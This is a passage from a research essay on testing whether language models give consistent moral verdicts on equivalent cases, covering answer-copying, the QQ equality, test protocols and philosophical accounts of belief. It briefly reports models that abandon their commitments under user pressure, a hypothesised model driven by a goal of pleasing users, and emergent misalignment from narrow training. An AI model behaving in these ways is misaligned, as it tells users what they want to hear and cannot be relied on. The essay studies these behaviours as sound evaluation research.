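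The test needs repeated runs of each case. With 100 runs per case, each estimated probability has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, and the difference between two of them has a margin of up to about 14. One run per case, as in the experiment by Nokhiz and colleagues, gives very little information about these probabilities. If a model gave every version of a scenario the same yes-or-no verdict 90% of the time, its verdicts would conflict in 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though it treated every version alike. That is about the rate Nokhiz and colleagues found, though the comparison is rough because some of their conflicts were not simple opposites.

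### What copying looks like

A simple model of copying comes from Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*. With probability *r*, the second answer repeats the first. Otherwise, the model answers the second question as if nobody had asked the first. The agreement rate in one conversation is then

*r* + (1 − *r*) × (agreement in fresh contexts).

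The model that calls A permissible 90% of the time and B 30% of the time gives both cases the same answer 34% of the time if it judges them independently. If it instead copies its first answer 80% of the time, the agreement rate rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.34, or 86.8%, whichever case comes first.

| Verdicts | Fresh contexts | A first | B first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both permissible | 27.0% | 77.4% | 29.4% |
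| Both impermissible | 7.0% | 9.4% | 57.4% |
| Only A permissible | 63.0% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Only B permissible | 3.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Agreement rate | 34.0% | 86.8% | 86.8% |

The model usually permits both actions if A comes first and usually forbids both if B does. It gives the two cases the same verdict nearly every time in either order, so a tester who looked only at the agreement rate would conclude that it treats them alike and that order has no effect.

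The copying is visible in the individual verdicts. The model calls B permissible 30% of the time when B comes first and 78% when it comes second, while the rate for A falls from 90% when A comes first to 42% when it comes second. Both shifts are 48 points because, under this model of copying, the size of the shift always equals *r* times the difference between *a* and *b*.

This check fails when the separate probabilities are equal. If *a* and *b* are both 0.7, the same amount of copying raises agreement from 58% to 91.6%, but the model still calls each action permissible 70% of the time, whether it comes first or second. The extra agreement could come from copying or from comparing the cases, and the tester has to intervene on the first answer to find out which.

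### The QQ equality

Psychologists have studied cases where the answers to two questions disagree equally often whichever question comes first. They call this the QQ equality, for "quantum question". Kang's example is a 1997 Gallup poll that asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. For Clinton, 50% said yes when his question came first and 57% when it came second, while for Gore, 68% said yes when his came first and 60% when it came second. Yet the two answers disagreed in 22.1% of cases in one order and 22.5% in the other.

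Busemeyer and Wang (2015) derive the equality from a theory that uses mathematics from quantum physics. In the theory, answering one question changes a person's state of mind before the next. They do not claim that the brain is a quantum computer. The equality held closely across 70 American survey experiments, most with more than 1,000 participants. Busemeyer and Wang take this as strong support for the theory because its prediction doesn't depend on any adjustable numbers.

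However, the copying model makes the same prediction. In the table above, the verdicts disagree 13.2% of the time in both orders. Kang proves that the disagreement rate is the same in both orders for any values of *a*, *b* and *r*, as long as the model copies equally often after either answer and in either order. A model that never copies also passes, as does one that applies a fixed principle to each case regardless of what came before. Passing the test therefore does not show how the model reached its answers.

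Researchers have had a similar argument about people. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* shows that models in which people sometimes repeat their first choice can produce the equality and fit the survey data about as well as the quantum theory does. In *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, Costello and Watts instead propose that people reason by ordinary probability with random noise, and that the first question primes the second.

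There is some evidence against simple copying in people. If copying were the cause, answers should shift the most on pairs of questions that get very different answers when asked separately. According to Kang, the quantum theorists found almost no such relationship in the surveys (a correlation of .04). The defenders of repeated choice object that pooling many people's answers can make a correct model look wrong. This is less of a problem for a tester who runs one language model on many pairs. The tester can plot the shift in each second verdict against the difference between the separate probabilities. Under simple copying, the points should fall near a straight line with slope *r*.

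A model can fail the QQ test if it copies one verdict more readily than the other. Suppose the model in the example repeats "permissible" 60% of the time and "impermissible" 90% of the time. The agreement rate is then 74.5% with A first and 92.5% with B first. The Göttingen trolley experiment had a similar imbalance, with more matches when Push came first, but it placed three other cases between the pair. Inside Science reports that the equality also failed in a survey with a third question between the other two. A tester who puts unrelated questions between paired cases to disguise the pair should not expect the equality to hold either.

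### Nearly certain answers

Kang tried the QQ test on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, using 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from old opinion surveys, three were survey pairs with the names changed, and five were new, such as whether each of two job candidates should get an interview. Kang recorded the model's probability for each answer to the first question, then inserted each answer in turn and recorded the probabilities for the second question. Multiplying the two gives the probability of every pair of answers, including pairs that would rarely appear in ordinary sampling.

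Thirteen of the 18 pairs failed the test and five passed, but these results mean little because the answers were nearly deterministic for 17 of the pairs. Kang calls a pair nearly deterministic if the model gave one answer a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements. A small influence can then flip an answer from almost always yes to almost always no, and quite different processes can produce the same pattern. Telling the model to answer as an average American adult would have in the year of the survey hardly helped, as seven of the eight pairs tested this way were still nearly deterministic.

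The answer labels also affected the results. Thirteen pairs had answers labelled A and B, and four of those pairs changed between passing and failing when Kang swapped the letters. For the Clinton and Gore questions, the difference in disagreement between the two orders was −56 points with one labelling and +92 with the other, so the average of +18 is not close to either result.

On one pair of survey questions, the model passed even though the order of the questions changed more than a third of its answers. In one order, it answered yes to both questions 38.7% of the time and no to both 61.3% of the time. In the other order, it always answered no to both. It passed because its two answers matched every time. A model that always copied its first answer would behave this way. The agreement could also have another cause, since Kang classes the pair as one about reciprocity, and a judge who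 has allowed something to one side has a reason to allow it to the other.

These results come from one model, the same one in which Armstrong found that changing the system prompt reversed the usual direction of coupling. But the models in that study were also nearly certain of most of their answers, so testers will probably have the same problem with other models. They could look for cases on which the model is less certain, for example by changing the number of lives at stake until it permits the action in 20% to 80% of fresh contexts. They could also ask for a rating instead of a yes or no.

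### A protocol

A more informative test would combine several conditions to compare three explanations of matching verdicts. The model may copy its first verdict regardless of the cases. It may detect that the cases are alike once both are in context, and make its verdicts match. Or it may apply a stable principle to each case, whether or not the other is in context.

| Condition | Copying | Recognition of likeness | Stable principle |
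|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pair, fresh contexts | Verdicts may differ | Verdicts may differ | Same verdict equally often |
| Equivalent pair, both sequential orders | Second verdict moves towards the first | Second verdict moves towards the first | No change from fresh contexts |
| Equivalent pair, both cases shown before any answer | Verdicts match, and the one given first decides | Verdicts match, whichever the model gives first | No change from fresh contexts |
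| Equivalent pair, first answer fixed to each value | Second verdict follows it | Second verdict follows it, or the model rejects the inserted answer | Second verdict stays the same |
| Unrelated first case, answer fixed | Second verdict still follows it | No effect | No effect |
| Contrast pair, one conversation | Verdicts move together | Verdicts stay apart | Verdicts stay apart |

The best way to distinguish a stable principle from copying or comparison is to present each case in a fresh context. If the model permits the action equally often in both cases without seeing them together, neither copying nor comparison can be responsible. But a fixed habit of answering can also produce this result. A model that said "yes" to everything would give consistent verdicts on every equivalent pair, so the tester should also ask in some runs whether the action is wrong.

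Comparing the two sequential orders shows whether the first case influences the judgment of the second. But copying the first verdict and recognizing that the cases are alike would have much the same effect, since either way the second verdict depends on the first. Suppose a model calls a nurse's action wrong and then judges a bank clerk who did something equivalent. It may answer "wrong" again because it is repeating itself or because it recognizes that the clerk's conduct is no better.

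The main way to separate copied agreement from like treatment is to replace the first case with an unrelated one. The unrelated case should use the same answer words and be about as long, but have no moral bearing on the second case. For instance, the tester could ask whether it is permissible to return a library book a day late and then ask about the bank clerk. Suppose that changing the fixed first answer from "impermissible" to "permissible" raises approval of the clerk from 20% to 80% when the first case is the nurse, but only from 30% to 60% when it is the library book. Roughly half of the 60-point effect then looks like a general carry-over of the answer, and the other half depends on some connection between the nurse and the clerk.

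That connection could still be superficial. Two cases about trolleys share many words, and a model might carry over a verdict because the texts look alike. The nurse and clerk cases reduce this risk if they share little vocabulary, for example if the nurse reads a patient's file out of curiosity and the clerk looks through a neighbour's account. The tester can compare them with a contrast pair that has almost identical wording, such as a surgeon who removes a kidney from a donor who has agreed and one who removes it from a donor who has not. A model that responds to moral likeness should give matching verdicts on the nurse and the clerk but different verdicts on the two surgeons. Switch and Push would be a poor contrast pair because philosophers disagree about whether their verdicts should differ.

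Very easy contrast pairs can fail to reveal copying. A model may be so sure that removing a kidney without consent is wrong that ordinary copying would not change its verdict. The tester therefore also needs some pairs in which the difference clearly matters but neither verdict is certain. Making the consent partial or the benefit larger could produce such pairs.

Showing the model both cases before it answers removes one source of confusion, because the model can compare them before committing to a verdict. The tester should vary both the order of the cases and the order of the verdicts. If the shared verdict depends on which case the model answers first, the first answer is probably still influencing the second. Varying the order will reveal less if the model has already decided both verdicts in its reasoning.

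Fixing the model's first answer is the most direct way to measure its effect on the second. Kang weights each inserted answer by how likely the model was to give it, because the model would rarely give some of them. The unweighted figures measure how strongly the model can copy, and the weighted figures measure how much copying affects its normal behaviour.

A tester could also let the model change its first verdict at the end. A model that responds to the likeness between the cases may judge its second verdict better and revise the first to match, whereas copying can only make the second verdict match the first.

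The results will not always point to one explanation. A model might have a fairly stable principle and also copy in a fifth of conversations. It might also lean away from its first answer, as many of Armstrong's models did. The protocol is therefore better at estimating the size of each influence than at sorting models into three kinds. The tester should report results for each pair and each order separately, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average, as they nearly did with Kang's two labellings.

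### Famous cases

Even in a fresh context, a model trained on the trolley literature may associate Switch with Push when the prompt contains only Switch. It could then give the textbook verdict on each case and appear to apply a stable principle when it has only learned what people usually say.

Models can supply a famous case from memory. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated an earlier experiment whose prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem" and then asked whether to pull the lever and how many people would die, without describing the case. Himmelreich compared this version with one that described the situation in full, and did the same for the footbridge case, which corresponds to Push. Each model answered each version 100 times in March 2026.

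| Share answering "yes" | Lever, named | Lever, described | Footbridge, named | Footbridge, described |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

Describing the cases instead of only naming them changed whether each model seemed to treat the two actions alike. GPT-4o seldom said yes to either action when given only the names, but with descriptions it always said yes to pulling the lever and never to pushing the man. o3-mini changed in the opposite direction. It hardly ever endorsed pushing when given only the name, but with a description it endorsed pushing in most runs and so usually gave both actions the same verdict.

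Many of the low figures come from refusals rather than disapproval. GPT-4o gave no clear answer to the named lever case 69% of the time, and o3-mini refused to answer the named footbridge case 86% of the time. When Himmelreich kept the name but changed the question from "Should I pull the lever?" to whether pulling it was "morally permissible", GPT-4o answered yes in 99% of runs. A test needs to record refusals separately, because counting them as "no" would show agreement between two cases that the model had declined to judge.

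Reversing a question can expose a fixed habit of giving the same answer. GPT-4o-mini, for example, answered "yes" to the lever case in every version, even one in which "yes" and "no" had swapped meanings.

Himmelreich's results do not show that a model reading Switch also recalls Push. To test for this, a tester could write unfamiliar pairs with the same causal structure as the famous ones and compare the results. If a model distinguishes Switch from Push but gives the same verdict on both cases of a matching unfamiliar pair, it has probably learned the famous verdicts without a principle that covers the new cases. Kang made a small check of this kind by replacing Clinton and Gore with the British politicians Tony Blair and Gordon Brown. Sensitivity to order differed substantially between the original and altered questions for one of three such pairs, but this sample is too small to support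 a conclusion.

Nobody has published arguments about whether the differences between the cases in a new pair matter, so the tester has to establish this another way, for example by asking several ethicists to classify each pair before giving it to any model.

Timing can also distort the comparison. Himmelreich gave the same version of GPT-4o the same named lever prompt on two dates nine days apart, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model. If a tester ran the fresh contexts one week and the shared conversations the next, a change like this could look like an effect of the format. Testers could guard against this by mixing the conditions at random within each session and repeating the sessions on several days.

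### Asking separately and grading together

Another way to rule out copying is to ask about each case in a fresh context and have a grader compare the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes such a test for political even-handedness, using 1,350 pairs of prompts that made similar requests from opposing political positions. Each model answered one prompt at a time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the two responses as a pair, looking for similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Even-handedness scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

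A model cannot raise its score in this test by copying, because it answers each prompt without seeing the other. The grader sees both full responses, so it can detect when identical verdicts rest on incompatible reasons, or when different verdicts follow from one principle. Counting matched verdicts would miss both. The method does not measure whether a model would recognise the likeness if it saw both cases, so it can complement the shared conversations but cannot replace them.

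It does depend on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual even-handedness judgments and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Graders that agree can still make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

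Nokhiz and colleagues also graded separate answers together, after Gemini-based agents and human annotators had translated them into logic. One of their examples shows how a grader can create a contradiction. One Llama answer described giving more money to small rural libraries as "morally justifiable" and "morally correct". Another said that favouring busy branches could be justifiable on utilitarian grounds. The translation turned the first answer into a strict obligation, which made the second inconsistent with it. But two policies can both be justifiable, and "morally correct" need not mean that every alternative is forbidden.

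A moral version of the test would be harder to grade than the political one. Opposing political requests should get equally good help, but paired moral cases may deserve different verdicts, and a capable grader can nearly always find a principle that excuses a difference. The tester should therefore decide in advance which differences are relevant and list them for the grader. Including pairs of answers to the same case, taken from two separate runs, would also help. If the grader finds conflicts in 15% of those pairs, a 15% rate between two different cases is no evidence that the model treats them differently.

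## What does agreement in one context show about a model's underlying judgment?

Matching verdicts in one context show that a model can treat two cases alike when they are presented together. Several different processes could make the verdicts match, so the match does not show that the model has an underlying judgment, meaning a stable disposition that produces its verdicts across contexts.

A model might judge a nurse who reads a patient's file out of curiosity and a bank clerk who looks through a neighbour's account. Given each case in a fresh context, it might call the nurse's conduct wrong in 90% of runs and the clerk's in 40%, but given both cases together, call both wrong in nearly every run. The model may have a principle about privacy but need the comparison to apply it. It may only be good at recognizing that two cases are alike. It may have no settled view, so its verdict depends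 on the context. Or it may avoid contradicting what it has already written.

### A principle that needs a comparison

People often fail to apply principles they hold. Someone who firmly believes in confidentiality may read about the clerk and think only about how little harm he did. If they then read about the nurse, they may remember that principle and realise that it covers the clerk too. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, mention a view of belief called fragmentation that fits such cases. On this view, different contexts may elicit different beliefs from the same person. A model might likewise connect confidentiality more readily with hospitals than with banks.

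When a model applies a principle only in the presence of a second case, it is hard to tell whether the model already had the principle or worked it out on the spot. If it already had the principle, other reminders should work too. A tester could present the clerk's case alone and ask the model to list the considerations that matter before judging the clerk. If the model then called his conduct wrong in about 90% of runs, the nurse's case would be just one of several reminders that work. If only the nurse's case had this effect, there would be less reason to think that the model had the principle beforehand.

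### A skill at recognising likeness

A teacher can often tell that two essays deserve the same mark before deciding what the mark should be. Similarly, a model may recognize that the nurse and the clerk differ only in irrelevant ways without this ability influencing its verdict when it sees the clerk alone. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar describe a similar gap in *Beyond Verdicts* (AAAI 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the moral competence of language models, where they argue that a model's grasp of moral concepts does not predict whether it will act on them, and that checking an answer is easier than producing one.

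However, noticing that two cases are alike does not determine which verdict they should share. A model that detected only the likeness between the nurse and the clerk could call both acceptable, and with separate rates of 90% and 40%, we would expect it to do so in some runs. If it nearly always calls both wrong, something else must favour that verdict, perhaps a view about privacy.

The model also has to distinguish differences that matter, such as whether a patient has consented, from those that don't, such as whether the case is set in a hospital or a bank. A model that did this correctly across hundreds of varied pairs would be doing much of what we expect from a person who holds a principle. But it might still lack any tendency to use these distinctions when it is given only one case.

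### Verdicts that each context constructs

A more sceptical explanation is that the model forms its verdict on the clerk each time from whatever the prompt makes prominent, rather than from an existing view. Some psychologists think people do the same.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) provide the best support for this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B decide who was at fault. Small changes, such as a different location or an extra irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as would change if the models judged the same text again. Retelling the dispute from another point of view changed 24.3%.

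The way the question was asked affected verdicts most. Using 1,200 texts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied whether the explanation came before the verdict, where the instructions appeared, and whether there were any instructions at all. Prompts that asked for a structured verdict produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. A model gave the same verdict under all three arrangements in just 35.7% of cases.

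That last figure probably overstates the instability. Without instructions, the models wrote free-form advice, which another model then sorted into five categories. Two people who sorted a sample into those categories agreed on only 66% of it, but they agreed on 89% when deciding only whether the advice blamed the narrator. The 1,200 texts also included equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so ambiguous disputes were probably more common among them than on the forum.

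*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the best evidence against the sceptical explanation. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher. Each model answered 16 prompts about every case, giving a probability for some and a decision for others, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

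Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case with a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

log-odds of yes = *a* + *b* × (log-odds of *z*),

where *a* and *b* depend on the prompt but not on the case. If each prompt led a model to construct an unrelated answer, its answers to some prompts would be no help in predicting the others. For the most capable models, predictions made in this way put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models were much harder to predict, and they often applied different thresholds when the same decision appeared as a bet or as a choice between two kinds of error. The strongest models hardly did this.

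These questions were about facts, and moral verdicts may not depend on a single number in the same way. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, also warn that even if models have degrees of confidence, the usual experiments may fail to track them. Still, the results show that a constructed answer need not be arbitrary, just as a person who multiplies 17 by 24 works out the answer each time and gets 408 each time.

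Smolin and Wilder's equation also suggests that matching verdicts could mislead a tester. A model might always judge the nurse's conduct worse than the clerk's, but use a lower threshold for "wrong" when it sees both. The two verdicts would then match even though its view of the cases had not changed. Ratings on a scale would show that it still judged the nurse's conduct worse, which yes-or-no verdicts would hide.

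### A coherent transcript

When a model's answers agree in one context, the model may only be avoiding contradicting its earlier text, as the effect of its first answer on its second might suggest. This effect seems partly separate from whatever produces the model's answers to single questions. Armstrong removed most of the effect by using a gentler method to erase the shared yes-or-no signal, and 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned models still gave the same answers as before to at least 90% of the questions when asked each one alone.

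Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), suggest that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might produce outputs that look unstable. A model with that goal would have a reason to give matching verdicts within a conversation, where the user could notice a conflict, but much less reason to match verdicts it had given other users.

But a wish for coherence does not explain which verdicts should match. A model that reconciles its verdicts on the nurse and the clerk, but not on two surgeons when only one has the donor's consent, must be able to tell which differences justify different verdicts, and that ability is a large part of moral knowledge.

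### Judgment as a pattern of dispositions

These explanations all assume that we know what it would be for a model to have an underlying judgment. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalism, the view that to believe something is to have suitable dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. Some dispositionalists count only dispositions to behave in certain ways or to enter other mental states, while others also count dispositions to have conscious experiences.

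In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits and counts conscious experience as part of belief. An extravert is somebody who tends to act and feel in certain ways, whatever brain processes produce those tendencies. For AI systems, whose consciousness is in doubt, Schwitzgebel proposes the term "belief*", which leaves experience out. A language model believes* something if it consistently says so when asked, often says so when it is relevant to another question, rarely denies it, and draws the obvious conclusions from it. These dispositions must also be fairly stable unless the model receives evidence against the claim.

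By this standard, a model that judges the clerk's conduct wrong should answer "wrong" when asked directly, advise a clerk tempted to look at a neighbour's account against it, and list the offence when asked to draft a code of conduct for the bank. Joint presentation tests only a small part of this pattern.

Fresh and shared contexts are both relevant to what the model judges, so neither one alone shows its "real" judgment. In the example, the model judges the nurse's conduct wrong in both formats. Its judgment of the clerk is what Schwitzgebel would call an in-between case, because it has some of the relevant dispositions and lacks others. On this view, once we know when the model condemns the clerk and when it doesn't, there is nothing more to discover about what it really thinks of him.

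Philosophers who identify beliefs with internal representations can disagree. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for such a representation, which Friedman and Duede summarise as accuracy, coherence, uniformity across domains and use in producing outputs. Suppose researchers found that a model represented the clerk's conduct as wrong in both formats, but that this representation influenced its verdict only when the nurse's case was also presented. A representationalist might conclude that the model always had the judgment but sometimes failed to use it. However, Friedman and Duede doubt that current methods for reading a model's internal states can settle such questions without observing its behaviour in many contexts.

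Schwitzgebel thought that models generally fell short of belief* outside common knowledge. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes preferred eggs to waffles. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said that the element two places to the right of manganese was iron, then concluded in the same answer that it was cobalt. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that newer models are more coherent, at least when they estimate probabilities.

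### Whose judgment is it?

If two people disagree about the nurse and the clerk, neither has contradicted themselves. Some philosophers think two conversations with one model are more like two people than like one person. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we interact with "quasi-agents" tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not with the abstract model. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a similar reply to the problem of unstable outputs, in which each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires.

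On this view, the model's separate verdicts do not conflict, because different agents gave them. But then agreement within a conversation is weak evidence of what the next agent will do, which is what users and developers usually want to know.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) defend the view that a mind, if there is one, may belong to a model as it runs in a single conversation. They reply to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks the transcript and the similar weights are too weak a link between one step of a conversation and the next. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama predicts the next token after 100 others, it draws on 64,000 internal links to them, each carrying 128 numbers. A model that judges the clerk after the nurse can therefore use much of its earlier processing of the nurse's case, as well as the word "wrong". But the model computed all of this from the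 text and its weights, so a tester can largely recreate it by sending the same transcript in a new query.

Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the mind belongs to a persona, such as the helpful character that developers create in training. If the same character appears in every conversation, the verdicts on the nurse and the clerk come from one mind, and a mismatch between fresh contexts again looks like an inconsistency.

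Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's answer depends on the individual conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times without giving a probability, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had in context. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions that followed another, though usually less well. Both the weights and the conversation therefore seem to matter. A model whose answers hardly varied could also have a figure of one half, because the figure describes only how the variation divides.

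### When verdicts match in fresh contexts

Verdicts that match across fresh contexts may come from an overly simple rule. A model that judges it wrong for anyone to open a private record without permission will give the same verdict on the nurse and the clerk. It will also give that verdict on a doctor who opens an unconscious patient's file to check for allergies. The tester needs contrast pairs like the nurse and the doctor to distinguish a principle about privacy from a habit of answering "wrong" whenever private records appear.

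A model can also judge two cases alike because it applies the same default to both. If it calls any unfamiliar conduct acceptable unless the prompt mentions serious harm, it may approve of both the nurse and the clerk without applying a view about privacy to either.

Giving the same verdict on every run doesn't show that a model has a stable underlying judgment either. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly ever changed their verdicts when van Nuenen and Sachdeva repeated a prompt, but a model can be almost certain of its answer to one prompt and equally certain of the opposite answer to another. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a related distinction between the strength of a belief and its stability within a wider system of beliefs. Claims with similar support when considered alone differed in stability, and the more stable ones tended to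 hold up better in the models' later behaviour. Two verdicts of "wrong" at 95% confidence may therefore not be equally stable.

Some matching verdicts may also reflect what philosophers call acceptance, or treating a claim as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. For example, a lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that a client is innocent. Friedman and Duede explain that belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance changes with the practical stakes. If a model condemns both the nurse and the clerk when acting as a company's compliance adviser but excuses both when acting as a friend, it may have accepted a strict policy for the adviser role.

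### Does the reconciliation last?

A person who decides that the clerk did wrong after all may still think so a week later, though researchers have rarely checked whether such changes last. The person can remember the comparison, talk about it, and apply what they learned to the next case of snooping.

A model with fixed weights and no memory between conversations cannot carry a revised judgment from one conversation to the next. Even if it reconciles the two cases in a thousand conversations, it will still answer "wrong" in 40% of runs when asked about the clerk in a new one. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish dispositional representations, which are in the weights and stay the same after training, from occurrent ones, which arise in response to a prompt and can change as the model reads new evidence. They add that people forget some of their beliefs too, so a model that loses what it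 learned in a conversation may still have changed its mind during it.

However, the reconciliation can still affect a conversation after the model that made it has been replaced. Some services switch models mid-conversation and give the new model the transcript. The new model may then follow the first model's comparison, while the first model starts without it when it talks to the next user.

Memory features extend this to later conversations. If a chat product saves a note that the nurse and the clerk both acted wrongly, and inserts it when the same user asks about a snooping landlord, the model can apply the earlier comparison. But the note affects only that user, only when the product retrieves it, and only until the user deletes it. A note that records the verdicts without the reasons may lead the model to condemn a landlord who had a good reason to look.

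Further training changes a model's weights, so it can change the verdicts that every user gets. Developers could train a model on conversations in which it compared cases well, hoping it would later judge each case as if it had made the comparison. But the model might learn a principle about privacy, a verdict about bank clerks, or a tendency to judge more harshly in general. Narrow training can have wide effects. Beckmann and Butlin discuss emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, gives it a broadly "evil" persona in unrelated contexts. Developers would therefore need to test the trained model on fresh contrast pairs as well as fresh equivalent pairs.

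### Testing the reasons as well as the verdicts

Reasonable people disagree about many moral cases, which makes it hard to score a model's verdicts. Yet 52 of the 69 papers in *Beyond Verdicts* compared verdicts with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowd workers. Only 28 tested whether verdicts were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions, and 10 tested whether they were reasonable.

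Snoswell and colleagues propose holding models to the same standard of reasonableness that we apply to each other. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar situations consistently, and makes only reasonable mistakes. People can cooperate with such an agent even when they disagree with it, because they can predict how it will respond to moral reasons.

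A model may approve of pushing a man in front of a trolley one day and condemn it the next, yet each verdict may be reasonable, since many people would accept either. Even consistent verdicts may rest on different reasons, as when a model condemns the nurse for breaching confidentiality and the clerk for wasting his employer's time. Snoswell and colleagues think a justification has value only if the agent would treat the same consideration as binding in other similar cases. A tester could therefore check, in fresh contexts, whether the reason a model gives for condemning the nurse also influences its verdict on the clerk.

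None of the surveyed papers investigated whether a model's justifications were the actual basis for its verdicts. The searches ended in July 2025. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) have since examined a related question, whether models that choose between two options only imitate rationales or follow a systematic decision structure.

Under the proposal in *Beyond Verdicts*, testers must still decide which situations are morally similar, but a model's stated reasons make disagreements about this easier to examine. For example, if a model cites the difference between intended and foreseen harm to distinguish Switch from Drop, a tester can check whether it applies the same distinction in other cases.

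### Which format matters for which use?

When someone asks a chatbot a single question about their own conduct, the model judges it without a comparison case, so the most relevant test for this use presents each case in a fresh context. If a clerk and a nurse separately ask whether they did wrong, the clerk doesn't benefit from the fact that the model would have treated them alike if it had seen both questions. The test should also vary how people tell their stories, because verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment often changed with the point of view. A developer could instruct the model to think of a comparable case before it answers. That might bring some of the benefits of joint presentation to single questions, though the result would depend on which case the model chose.

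For long conversations, testers need to present the cases one after the other, in both orders. Users reasonably expect a model to remember what it said and to explain any change. But as Armstrong points out, a mistaken early answer can lead to mistakes in later ones. A good test would include conversations in which the first verdict is wrong, and check whether the model corrects it when a later case exposes the error. Models should also keep good verdicts when users push back. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, found that models abandoned their commitments under pressure in conversation, though newer models were more stable.

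When an agent handles many cases, such as privacy complaints, fairness between the people involved is a concern. If it judges all the complaints in one context, the result of one may depend on which others came before it. If it judges each in a fresh context, the order cannot matter, but the agent may treat similar complaints differently because it cannot compare them. The developer should test both arrangements, running each complaint several times and varying the order of the queue. One possible compromise is to judge each complaint separately and then have a model check similar ones for unexplained differences.

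Paired cases test only part of such an agent's work. Snoswell and colleagues point out that nearly all the evaluations they surveyed used short cases in which someone had already selected the morally relevant facts. A real agent may have to find the breach of privacy in a long record of emails and database logs. It could pass every test on the nurse and the clerk and still fail to notice the clerk's breach in such a record.

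Models that grade other models' answers need different tests for different tasks. If a grader scores many answers in one context, its early scores may influence later ones, so testers should compare its scores with those it gives in fresh contexts. But a grader that decides whether two answers treat like cases alike needs both answers in the same context. For that task, it may be enough that the grader can recognise moral similarity between the cases, even if its judgments of the individual cases are unstable.
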